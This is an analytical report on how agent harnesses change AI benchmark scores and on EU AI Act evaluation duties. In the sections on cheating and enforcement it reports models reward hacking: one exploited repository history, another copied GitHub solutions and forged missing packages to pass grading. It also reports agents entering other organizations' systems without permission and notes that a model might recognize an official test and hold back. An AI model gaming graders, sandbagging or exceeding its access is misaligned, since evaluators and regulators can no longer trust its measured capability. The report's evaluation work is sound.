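In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a harder test by tuning on one benchmark and scoring on two others. For each combination of model and harness, they collected three attempts at each of 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. Their program compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and wrote pieces of advice, each with a trigger that determines when the model receives it. One piece prompts the model to check its work against the task's requirements even after its tests pass.

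The program then replayed the triggers on transcripts from other tasks and discarded advice that would appear almost everywhere or mainly in successful runs. A separate review removed advice tied to one task's solution. The team froze the harness before the final tests. The neutral harness was mini-SWE-agent on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and Terminus 2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. These are the scores before and after tuning, averaged over three runs.

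| Model | Harness | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Neutral | 65.5% → 69.0% | 85.4% → 86.5% |
| | Native | 55.8% → 63.7% | 86.5% → 89.9% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Neutral | 63.4% → 67.3% | 77.5% → 82.0% |
| | Native | 60.2% → 61.9% | 82.0% → 83.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Neutral | 73.2% → 76.4% | 84.3% → 86.5% |
| | Native | 70.8% → 75.2% | 89.9% → 95.5% |

Most of these gains are individually small enough to be due to chance, but all twelve are positive, which would be very unlikely if tuning had no effect. The team is promoting its own method, so an independent replication would be valuable.

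Choosing a harness on separate tasks is also risky, because the better type of harness can change with the tasks. Before tuning, all three models scored higher in the neutral harness on DeepSWE but higher in their native harnesses on Terminal-Bench. The two benchmarks used different neutral harnesses, but an evaluator who relied on results from one benchmark to choose a type of harness for the other would have chosen the wrong type for every model. Development tasks have to be separate from the final tasks but similar in kind.

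Differences in design help explain why these results look better than those of Wang, Zhu and colleagues. AHE could revise the whole harness in response to a limited set of tasks, while HarnessCompass barred task-specific changes and TransHarness added only selected advice. HarnessCompass and TransHarness were also compared only with their starting harnesses, whereas AHE was compared with five attempts in the original harness as well. A tuned harness can improve on the original but still be a worse use of computing power than making more attempts with the original.

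Xia and colleagues provide some direct evidence that the tuning method matters. They ran four methods with the same DeepSeek model, starting harness and transcripts, then tested the resulting harnesses on DeepSWE. TransHarness gained 3.2 points, two others gained 0.3, and Meta-Harness, which searches more freely through the harness's code, lost 4.1. Meta-Harness and TransHarness gained similar amounts on tasks the original harness had failed, 12.7 and 13.0 points respectively. But Meta-Harness lost 16.8 points on tasks the original harness had solved, compared with 9.7 for TransHarness.

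The amount of tuning data mattered too. TransHarness lowered the DeepSWE score by 3.2 points with 25 source tasks and by 2.4 points with 50, and raised it only with 75 or more. An evaluator with a small development set could therefore lower scores by tuning a good harness.

TransHarness's main result shows how unequal tuning can change a ranking. Xia and colleagues report that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 95.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 5.6 points above GPT-6 Astra. But Astra's 89.9% is a public score from Terminus 2, which the team did not tune. In Terminus 2, DeepSeek's model scored 84.3%, 5.6 points below Astra. Moving it to its native harness closed the gap, and tuning that harness put it ahead.

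## Harness rules on three public leaderboards

A public leaderboard needs a rule about harnesses, or its scores will be as hard to compare as DeepSeek's tuned score and GPT-6 Astra's untuned one. Three prominent leaderboards have chosen different rules. SWE-Bench Pro began with a single harness, set by the evaluator, for every model. The Coding Agent Index ranks whole products. ARC-AGI-3 at first banned harnesses and now has two official ones.

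### Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, launched SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025 with 1,865 programming tasks, of which 731 are public. It ran every model in SWE-agent and reported that GPT-5 led with 23.3%. Scale had limited each attempt to 50 turns and two dollars, according to Ecosyste.ms' *SWE-Bench Pro*, a copy of the project's release notes. It then removed the cost limit and allowed 250 turns. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 36.3% in the early results on Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* project page and has 41.8% on the current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. All three scores came from runs in SWE-agent, so using the same harness was not enough to make them comparable.

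Articles about harnesses often quote two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on this benchmark. MPT Solutions' *The model doesn't matter, the harness does*, for example, contrasts 45.9% in Scale's harness with 55.4% in Claude Code. The 45.9% comes from Scale's leaderboard, but the origin of the 55.4% is unclear. MPT Solutions credits another company's analysis. A chart by Quesma (2026), dated 6 April, labels the figure self-reported, but Anthropic's system card for the model gives lower scores.

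Two other teams ran Opus 4.5 themselves. Augment Code, which makes the coding agent Auggie, tested the model in three products, and *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026) reports the results. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, ran the model in the neutral harness Terminus 2 for its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

| Source | Harness | Score of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
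| Scale Labs | SWE-agent | 45.9% |
| Joobandi | Claude Code | 49.8% |
| Joobandi | Cursor | 50.2% |
| CAIS | Terminus 2 | 51.4% |
| Joobandi | Auggie | 51.8% |
| Anthropic | not named | 51.6% with extended thinking, 52.0% without |
| Unknown | Claude Code | 55.4% |

If the flip rate is 13%, as in the rerun test, the difference between two runs on 731 tasks has a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Augment's three results are within 2.1 points of one another, so the order of the three products could be due to chance. The 55.4% result is more than four standard deviations above Augment's run of the same model in the same harness, so chance is unlikely to explain it. If that result is accurate, the two setups differed in some other way.

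The traceable scores still show a gap of about four to six points between Scale's run and everyone else's, but they don't support the idea that Opus 4.5 needs Claude Code, because it did at least as well in Terminus 2. The tests may account for a little of the variation. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* code page says that Scale removed some outdated tests on 9 February 2026, including ones that required the year to be 2025. A correct fix could have failed such a test in January 2026, and Augment published its results on 4 February, before the removal.

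Evaluators already knew about harness effects of this size. In June 2025, Epoch AI found that a good harness could raise scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 20%, according to Future AGI's *Coding Agent Harness Benchmarks*. Claude 3.7, for example, went from 62.3% to 70.2% in a custom harness.

### The switch to mini-SWE-agent

Scale AI added mini-SWE-agent to its published code on 28 October 2025. It described the results as "comparable to SWE-Agent for Sonnet 4.5", but that covers only one model. An asterisk now marks the top five rows on the leaderboard as mini-SWE-agent runs: two versions of Meta's Muse Spark, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scale gives no date for the switch, but it probably happened early in 2026, because GPT-5.2-Codex has no asterisk and Opus 4.6 has one.

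Scale left the older rows in place, which makes progress over time hard to judge. Opus 4.6 scores 51.9% in mini-SWE-agent, six points above Opus 4.5 in SWE-agent. Anthropic itself reported 52.0% for Opus 4.5 and, according to Quesma, 53.4% for Opus 4.6, a much smaller improvement. This suggests that most of the six points could come from the change of harness, but the check is rough because Anthropic may have changed its own setup between the two models.

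A fault in mini-SWE-agent may have raised some of the newer scores. The benchmark's containers included a folder with each project's full version history, where an agent could find the official fix. Unlike SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent did not hide this folder when it listed files. Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, cites a user's report from March 2026 that Opus 4.6 exploited the history on 21 of 100 tasks. Scale has not disclosed whether the marked rows come from before or after the repair.

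### The three-harness test in SWE-Bench Pro V2

Scale and Reflection AI released a second version in September 2026. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe repairing or removing 480 of the 731 public tasks, many of which had rejected correct solutions. That left 642 of the original tasks. This version no longer uses a single harness. Most Claude models ran in Claude Code and the GPT models in Codex, while Gemini, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the open models ran in mini-SWE-agent. The paper therefore reports each score for a "system", meaning a combination of model, harness and reasoning setting.

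They also tested how much the harness matters by running three open models in three neutral harnesses. The table gives the share of all 642 tasks solved and, in brackets, the number solved from a harder set of 51 tasks.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% (45) | 96.0% (41) | 97.7% (45) |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (43) | 96.6% (44) | 96.4% (44) |
| Inkling | 89.9% (29) | 84.1% (21) | 91.6% (32) |

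The harness makes little difference for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, though their ranking changes. Kimi leads in two harnesses, and GLM leads by only 0.6 points in the third. Inkling scores 7.5 points lower in Pi than in OpenCode. Across individual passes and failures, the choice of task explains 31.7% of the variance, the model 2.65%, the interaction between model and harness 0.36%, and the harness 0.29%. Nearly all the rest is variation from run to run. The interaction explains about a seventh as much variance as the model, whereas it explained more than the model in Zhang and colleagues' nine-cell grid.

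Scores this close to 100% leave little room for any harness to raise them, so the small effect may not carry over to harder tasks. As in the rerun test, token use varied more than accuracy. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent.

The experiment included no Claude or GPT model and no native harness, so it is limited as evidence about the main ranking. In that ranking, Kimi K3 scores 97.5% in mini-SWE-agent and GPT-6 Astra scores 96.9% in Codex. The difference is too small to rank them, and nobody has published Astra's score in mini-SWE-agent on these tasks.

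### The Coding Agent Index

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, started its Coding Agent Index in May 2026. The index is the average of three benchmarks that cover changes to real software projects (132 tasks), terminal work (66) and questions about a codebase (124). Each agent attempts every task three times. The *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes each row as "an agent variant, not a model", so the same model can appear several times with different harnesses or reasoning settings.

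In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led the index with 70, while GPT-6 Astra in Codex, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 each scored 67, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The index has been revised twice since then, so newer scores aren't comparable with these.

A buyer choosing between finished products can use such a ranking directly if their work resembles the tasks. Because the ranking compares products, it can't show that Fable 5.1 is a better model than Astra, or how Astra would do in another company's harness. It also can't isolate progress between two versions of a model if the vendor updated its harness between them.

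A model's row can include another model's work. Some tasks involve finding and exploiting security flaws, and vendors' safety systems may refuse them. Certain agents then hand the task to a different model, often a weaker one, and Artificial Analysis scores the finished attempt as usual. If the agent stops instead, the attempt gets zero. Artificial Analysis publishes refusal rates, which show the most that refusals could have lowered a score. If 2% of attempts end in refusal, for example, refusals have lowered the score by at most two points.

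Artificial Analysis has designed a separate comparison to isolate the effect of the harness. Its results page, *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, lists the comparison as "coming soon". The design runs GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, in a range of harnesses, both at maximum reasoning effort. Each harness keeps its default settings unless its developer or Z.ai, which makes GLM, has published settings for GLM-5.3-Flash. GPT-6 Luna gets the same settings, apart from changes needed to connect to OpenAI. The comparison could show whether a harness that suits one model also suits the other, but settings chosen for GLM may put Luna at a disadvantage.

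### Why ARC-AGI-3 first ruled out harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small two-dimensional games with no instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. For each level a model completes, the score depends on how many actions it took compared with a human:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

The ratio cannot exceed 1.15, and later levels count for more. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level. Anything that makes a model explore the same game again therefore lowers its score, including a harness that loses the model's earlier conclusions.

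When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, its official leaderboard used no harness in ARC Prize's sense. Every model got the same short prompt and no tools, and its visible reply carried over to the next turn. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a developer who knows the games can write strategies into the harness, so the score would partly measure the developer's intelligence. ARC Prize also argued that a future general intelligence shouldn't need outside help tailored to each task. Developers could still submit systems with harnesses to a separate community leaderboard.

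In the paper, ARC Prize supports the rule with an experiment. It hired researchers to build harnesses with three public games in mind, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. In a variant of one game, TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. In another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that gains from a specially engineered harness on familiar games don't carry over to unfamiliar ones.

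That conclusion doesn't follow from this pair of games, because TR87 was not one of the three that the researchers had targeted. The Duke harness succeeded on one untargeted game and failed on another, so its benefit is uneven. The success also shows, as the paper acknowledges, that the model could understand that game's display and controls well enough to win, so the 0% without a harness had some other cause.

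Critics objected to the rule from the start. *momom2's Shortform* compared it to forbidding models to reason step by step on the first ARC benchmark. OpenAI made a more specific complaint in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. ARC Prize's software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game repeatedly.

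OpenAI changed both behaviours, keeping the private reasoning and using compaction instead of deletion. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. Neither change adds knowledge of the games, so ARC Prize's worry about hand-written strategies doesn't apply to them. OpenAI gains from higher scores, and it recommends that evaluators use its settings when comparing models. Still, the experiment shows that the original rule penalized a model that OpenAI had trained to rely on its retained reasoning.

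### The two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses

ARC Prize changed the rule in September 2026 with *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports its results for the model and introduces two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every vendor and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness adds the vendor's own way of managing context, which for Astra means retained private reasoning and compaction. These are the scores on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps unpublished but has to send to vendors' servers during testing. Costs are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

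| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

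ARC Prize says that one harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the other measures how well a model does with the memory features its vendor designed for it. It still holds that a future general intelligence should succeed in the Standard harness. It treats outside tools differently from memory features, however. When Astra could also write and run code, ARC Prize treated the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no such help.

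In the Standard harness, Astra scores almost 18 points higher with no reasoning than with low reasoning. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. It may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affects the score.

The Next Web notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the first score comes from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. That 55-point gain involved no change of harness, so The Next Web's headline understates the model's improvement. Sol also reached only 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI gave it similar memory features.

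Comparisons between vendors are less settled. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% at high effort in July, while Astra scored 54.8% at high effort in the Standard harness. When Astra's 99.9% appeared, no Anthropic model had a comparable result. Willison noted that Claude Fable 5 had no published result.

Other companies have since put Opus 5 in their own harnesses. NVIDIA reports 100%, and Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar result with an open-source toolkit. Both compare these scores with the official 30%, but outsiders can't normally run the semi-private games, so their scores are probably for the public ones. Both companies are also promoting their software. Still, the results make it likely that Opus 5, like Astra, scores much lower in the Standard harness than it would in some others. They don't show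 which model's score drops more, and the fairness of the Standard ranking depends on that.

### What leaderboards and vendors disclose

ARC Prize now labels every ARC-AGI-3 result with its harness and publishes the testing code and game replays. On the original SWE-Bench Pro board, readers have to find the asterisk and a note that rows in grey had a 50-turn limit. Scale Labs is clearer on *SWE Atlas*, its board for questions about codebases. The harness appears next to the model's name in most rows, so readers can see both the ranking and the effect of the harness. For example, GPT-5.4 scores 40.8 in Codex and 36.3 in mini-SWE-agent, while Opus 4.6 scores 33.3 in Claude Code and 30.0 in mini-SWE-agent.

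Vendors' own tables are less consistent. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 names the harness for Terminal-Bench and warns that a rival's score comes from a different one, but it names no harness for SWE-Bench Pro. It also describes SWE-Bench Pro as having 1,865 tasks, although Scale keeps more than half of them private, so it is unclear which tasks Anthropic ran.

Knowing which harness a vendor used may not be enough to reproduce its score. OpenAI reported 56.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex on SWE-Bench Pro, according to Morph. Augment got 46.5% with the same model in Codex, and Scale got 41.0% in SWE-agent. So two runs in the same vendor's harness can differ more than runs in two different harnesses. Versions, limits, reasoning settings and grading also have to match.

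Reported scores can also change around a launch, as they did for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The draft that journalists received gave its ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, and the published post gave 99.99%. The Next Web reports that *Fortune* compared saved copies of the post and found that five other metrics had changed after publication. OpenAI attributed variation of a few points to differences in the model checkpoint, the harness and the run. That is plausible, but readers can't check such an explanation unless the vendor says what it changed with each revision.

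*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, comes closer to the Harness Card that Zhang and colleagues proposed. It lists version numbers for most of the harnesses, the tools each one offers, and any changes DeepSeek made to connect its model. It also gives scores in four releases of Claude Code, which range from 68.4% to 69.8% on DeepSWE and from 87.3% to 88.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so the exact release mattered little for this model.

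### Cheating, cost and continuity

A fixed harness prevents a vendor from tuning the software, but it doesn't stop a model from cheating. While preparing SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it had apparently solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The new version lets the agent connect only to its model, and grades the finished code in a fresh container so that hidden changes to the agent's machine don't affect the result. Some models had forged missing software packages in ways that would otherwise have passed grading.

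These restrictions suit a test of programming ability better than a ranking of products, because Claude Code and Codex normally have web search and Scale switches it off. Artificial Analysis gives agents internet access on the software-project tasks and checks for cheating afterwards. A program scans the record for signs that the agent found the published solution, and a Claude model reviews suspicious cases. On the terminal tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 reviews every attempt that passed. This keeps the product closer to what customers use, but it relies on the reviewer's judgment, and Claude models review attempts by Claude as well as by its competitors.

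ARC Prize sees the main risk as developers building knowledge of the games into a harness. To demonstrate this, it published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. This doesn't work on unpublished games. The Provider Adapter also leaves less room for built-in game knowledge than an unrestricted harness would, because it covers only how a vendor's system remembers the conversation.

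ARC Prize checks for overfitting by comparing scores on public and semi-private games, but its documents conflict on which set is harder. The public games are easier according to the original paper but harder according to ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones in the official harness, which is consistent with the paper.

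The cost of following these rules varies widely. Claude Code attempts on SWE-Bench Pro V2 cost $2.90 on average, or about $1,900 for all 642 tasks, so adding a second harness would be affordable. The Coding Agent Index needs 966 attempts for each new combination of model, harness and settings. ARC Prize's six Standard runs of Astra cost about $240,000 together, and the six Provider Adapter runs added $118,000. Each of the twelve runs exceeded the testing policy's $10,000 maximum for a single run. ARC Prize runs each condition only once, so differences of a point or two between the Provider Adapter scores mean little.

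The leaderboards' operators have all found it difficult to keep a rule fixed for long. The Coding Agent Index has had eight versions since May 2026. Artificial Analysis has replaced the original software benchmark, moved to newer editions of Terminal-Bench and changed how it grades the codebase questions, so scores from May and November measure different things. Scale's first board mixes two harnesses and two turn limits, and its second version uses different tasks.

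ARC Prize kept its Standard harness when it added the Provider Adapter, so readers can still compare Astra with Sol. Scale could have done something similar by running a few older models in mini-SWE-agent when it switched. Even two or three such runs would have given a rough idea of how many points the new harness added and whether that number varied by model.

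## The EU AI Act: which harness counts as proper testing?

The European Union's AI Act gives evaluation results legal weight, but the official texts don't name a harness for producing them. Providers must evaluate any "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", which roughly means a model as capable as the most advanced ones. Article 55, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires providers to use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm.

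The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who drafted the detailed safety rules assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties through its AI Office. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission may demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the market, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

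Providers do most of the testing, but under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself. It can do so to judge compliance when the provider's information isn't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of an infringement, before opening formal proceedings.

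The AI Office has started to use these powers. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, partly about external evaluation, after the companies' agents got into other organizations' systems without permission, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month.

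### What the Code of Practice asks of elicitation

The details are in a voluntary code of practice. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the code as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and DeepSeek aren't on the Commission's list of signatories. Providers that don't sign have to show compliance by other means.

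The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Its Appendix 3.2 lists ways to achieve this, including changes to scaffolding, tools, prompts and computing budget. At minimum, a provider must match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model in its risk scenarios. It must also match the model's expected use, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access".

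Testing a model the way misusers would use it points to the best-harness design, because someone planning a cyberattack can try Claude Code, Codex, Pi and OpenHands, keep whichever works best with a given model and rewrite that harness's prompts. How much of this a provider has to copy depends on the attacker in its scenario. A lone amateur would probably use an existing product, while a professional group could build its own harness. If the model's weights are public, the group could also retrain the model to fit the harness. In *CoEvoBench*, GPT-6 Astra did this with a small model in a day.

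The Code doesn't say how much effort providers should expect from people who misuse a model. Its separate rules on protecting models from theft describe one kind of outside attacker, a group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. If a provider's cyberattack scenario included such a group, a single run in a default harness would reflect far less effort than the group could make.

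To match expected use, testing should include the model's native harness. Many customers use Claude models in Claude Code, so a test in mini-SWE-agent alone would leave out the compaction and subagents those customers have. The same requirement also covers other companies' harnesses, because a provider must consider how people already use similar models if it knows about that use and can't rule it out for its own model. OpenAI, for example, could hardly rule out that customers will run a new GPT model in Cursor or OpenCode.

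The word "equivalent" leaves room for a substitute, but experiments suggest reading it strictly. OpenHands and Pi are both general coding harnesses, yet Claude Opus 5's scores in them differed by 27 points on Terminal-Bench 4. A provider could defend a substitute by showing that it produces about the same scores as the real product, but a list of matching features wouldn't be enough.

Appendix 3.2 does not call for a common harness. The argument for one rests on Article 55's "standardised protocols" and on the Code's requirement that results be reproducible. Public tools and technical standards make results easier to reproduce. Other parts of the Code are closer to a grid design. Samwald and colleagues list rerunning an evaluation in different environments, varying individual parts of it and measuring statistical power among the ways to show that a result is valid.

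Taken together, the elicitation duties favour testing in both the native harness and the strongest harness the evaluator can find or build, then judging the risk by the higher result. If a model can break into a test network in one realistic harness, its failure in another doesn't make it safe. This is an interpretation, and no court has ruled on it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that even the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

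Providers must tell the AI Office how they elicited the model and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the samples include full transcripts, the office could see that a run failed because a command hung. Some of this information is already public. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reported methods with Appendix 3.2, and its entries include flexible token limits in cyber evaluations.

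A new harness can also make an old safety report out of date. A provider must update its report if it has good reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples include access to additional tools and material changes in how products integrate the model. A major release of Claude Code or Codex could therefore require a new assessment even if the model inside it stayed the same.

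### When a new model counts as "similarly safe"

The choice of harness could matter most where the Code lets a provider do less testing. A provider may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks. The provider must still run its own evaluations, but it doesn't need independent evaluators for that risk before or after release. If the model qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, the provider can also skip the six-monthly update of its safety report.

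The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or have completed a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable and that the AI Office has received. The provider needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, so it will usually be one of the provider's own. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet all of these conditions:

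| Subject | Condition for the new model |
|---|---|
| Risk scenarios | The provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen |
| Benchmark scores | All scores on relevant, state-of-the-art, "light-weight" benchmarks are lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error" |
| Characteristics | No known difference in capabilities, tools, safeguards or the like could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there are no other grounds to expect one |

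Appendix 2.2 allows a provider to disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk, but requires the provider to include "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, including measurement error. It doesn't specify which harness to use or require both models to run in the same one.

Suppose a provider trains a model in the current version of its own harness, then tests it and an older model on 400 simulated hacking tasks. The numbers in this example are invented.

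| Harness | Reference model | New model | Difference | Benchmark condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 44% | 40% | −4 | Met |
| Native | 46% | 50% | +4 | Not met |

The native harness adds two points to the older model's score and ten to the newer one's, and whether the new model qualifies depends on this interaction. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since at a flip rate of 13% the standard deviation of each gap is 1.8 points, and each gap is a little over twice that. A margin for error doesn't solve the problem, because the new model would still qualify in the neutral harness if the provider required it to score at least three points lower, about the usual 5% threshold for a one-sided test.

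Mixing harnesses could make the results look even better for the provider. If the provider compared the new model's 40% in the neutral harness with the 46% it had already published for the older model in the native harness, the new model would seem six percentage points weaker.

Something similar has happened with two real models, though not in a test for dangerous abilities. On the professional projects in *Agents' Last Exam*, GPT-5.5 led GPT-5.4 by 0.6 points in OpenClaw and by 16.8 points in their native harness. Someone who tested them only in OpenClaw could have concluded that they were about equally capable.

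Other parts of the Code should prevent a provider from relying on the neutral result alone. Providers must run these benchmarks under the rules for full model evaluations, which require the testing to match expected use. In the invented example, that means testing in the native harness. A provider that knew about the 50% score would also fail the condition on known differences in capability. But a provider that never ran the native test wouldn't know, so the exemption gives providers a reason to test less. The Code could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that requires both models to be run in every harness customers are expected to use.

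If two models were equally capable and the provider compared them on four independent benchmarks, the new model would score higher on at least one of them about 94% of the time by chance (1 − 0.5⁴). Requiring *all* its scores to be no higher is therefore too strict without some tolerance, and testing in more harnesses would increase the need for it. But the Code doesn't define "negligible", and a tolerance of four points would let the new model in the example qualify in both harnesses.

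### What outside evaluators must receive

If a model doesn't qualify as similarly safe, the provider must have independent outside evaluators test it, unless the provider searches early and can't find qualified ones. The provider must give evaluators adequate access to the model, which may include its private reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. It must also give them information such as the system prompt and past test results, and enough computing power for long runs and reruns. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

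The vendor's harness isn't on this list, but an evaluator has a good argument for requesting it. Outside evaluations must meet the same elicitation standard as internal ones, and evaluators can't match a model's expected use without the product's harness or enough detail to build an equivalent. Samwald and colleagues also specify that a list introduced by "including" is a minimum, so a harness can be part of adequate access even though the Code doesn't mention it.

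For Claude Code and Codex this hardly matters, because evaluators can get them without the provider's help. It matters more for a harness that a company uses only internally, perhaps to produce its own dangerous-capability scores. Evaluators also need the vendor's instructions, such as OpenAI's warning about the "phase" label on GPT-5.3-Codex's messages.

The Code requires engineering support for finding and fixing software bugs or refusals that artificially lower a score. That would cover a dropped label or a hanging shell. It is less clear whether this requirement covers tuning the harness for each model, where equal effort is hard to define. Evaluators also have to design and debug the tests and analyse the results within twenty business days, which may leave little time for tuning.

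The Commission can ask for more when it does the testing itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to request source code, model weights and every level of access that the provider's employees have. It may also require the provider to turn off logging that would reveal what the Commission is doing. The provider must make sure that no technical constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

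Employee-level access seems to include an internal harness. A provider might object that the regulation covers elements of the *model* and that a harness is separate software. The Code's safety chapter partly answers this objection. It applies to models rather than complete AI systems, but it also says that risk assessment should consider the software that others may integrate a model into.

If the Commission relied on its tests to propose a fine, the provider would have at least 21 days to submit a written response of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The choice of harness would be an obvious thing to challenge. A result that held in several harnesses would be much easier to defend than one from a single official setup.

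### An official harness or the developer's own

The AI Office may be building something close to a common harness. The EU AI Act Newsletter reported that the office planned a €9.08 million tender for technical help, and that one of its six parts was for software to evaluate agents. The office also has some experience with such testing, as one of three members of an international network of AI safety institutes that ran agent tests for a joint cybersecurity exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

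Official work on evaluation has mostly addressed other questions. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes using safety benchmarks alongside capability measures to identify risky models. It describes such benchmarks as still in development and doesn't represent the Commission's position. In February 2026, staff from the AI Office and the research centre published a paper in *Science* on how to get useful information from evaluations without excessive burden (described in Joint Research Centre, *New paper in Science*, 2026). Burden is also a concern when choosing harnesses, because each additional one requires more runs.

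The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of companies that have signed the Code, and the taskforce could agree on a common approach. At its July 2026 meeting, the safety discussion covered monitoring models after release and when a provider may respond to a competitor's unsafe model, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The rules for outside evaluators are also unfinished. In a call for workshop participants, the European Commission said it was still working with experts on requirements for evaluators' independence and qualifications.

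With a fixed official harness, the AI Office could compare providers with one another and follow a provider's models over time, and outside experts could repeat the tests. No company could improve its position by changing the software. But a fixed harness can understate a risk. GPT-6 Astra's scores at maximum effort differed by 36 points between the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses. If a hacking test had a similar gap, a regulator using only the common harness would miss much of the model's ability. A well-known official harness might also make it easier for a model to recognize a test and hold back, which providers should guard against under the Code.

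The developer's harness shows what customers can do with the product, and the developer knows which settings suit the model. But using that harness lets the developer shape its own test, and it wants a low score on a test for dangerous abilities, unlike on a public coding benchmark. Without falsifying anything, it could supply a harness that works well for ordinary programming and poorly for hacking. When it seeks the exemption for similarly safe models, it also benefits from a harness that suits the older model better than the new one.

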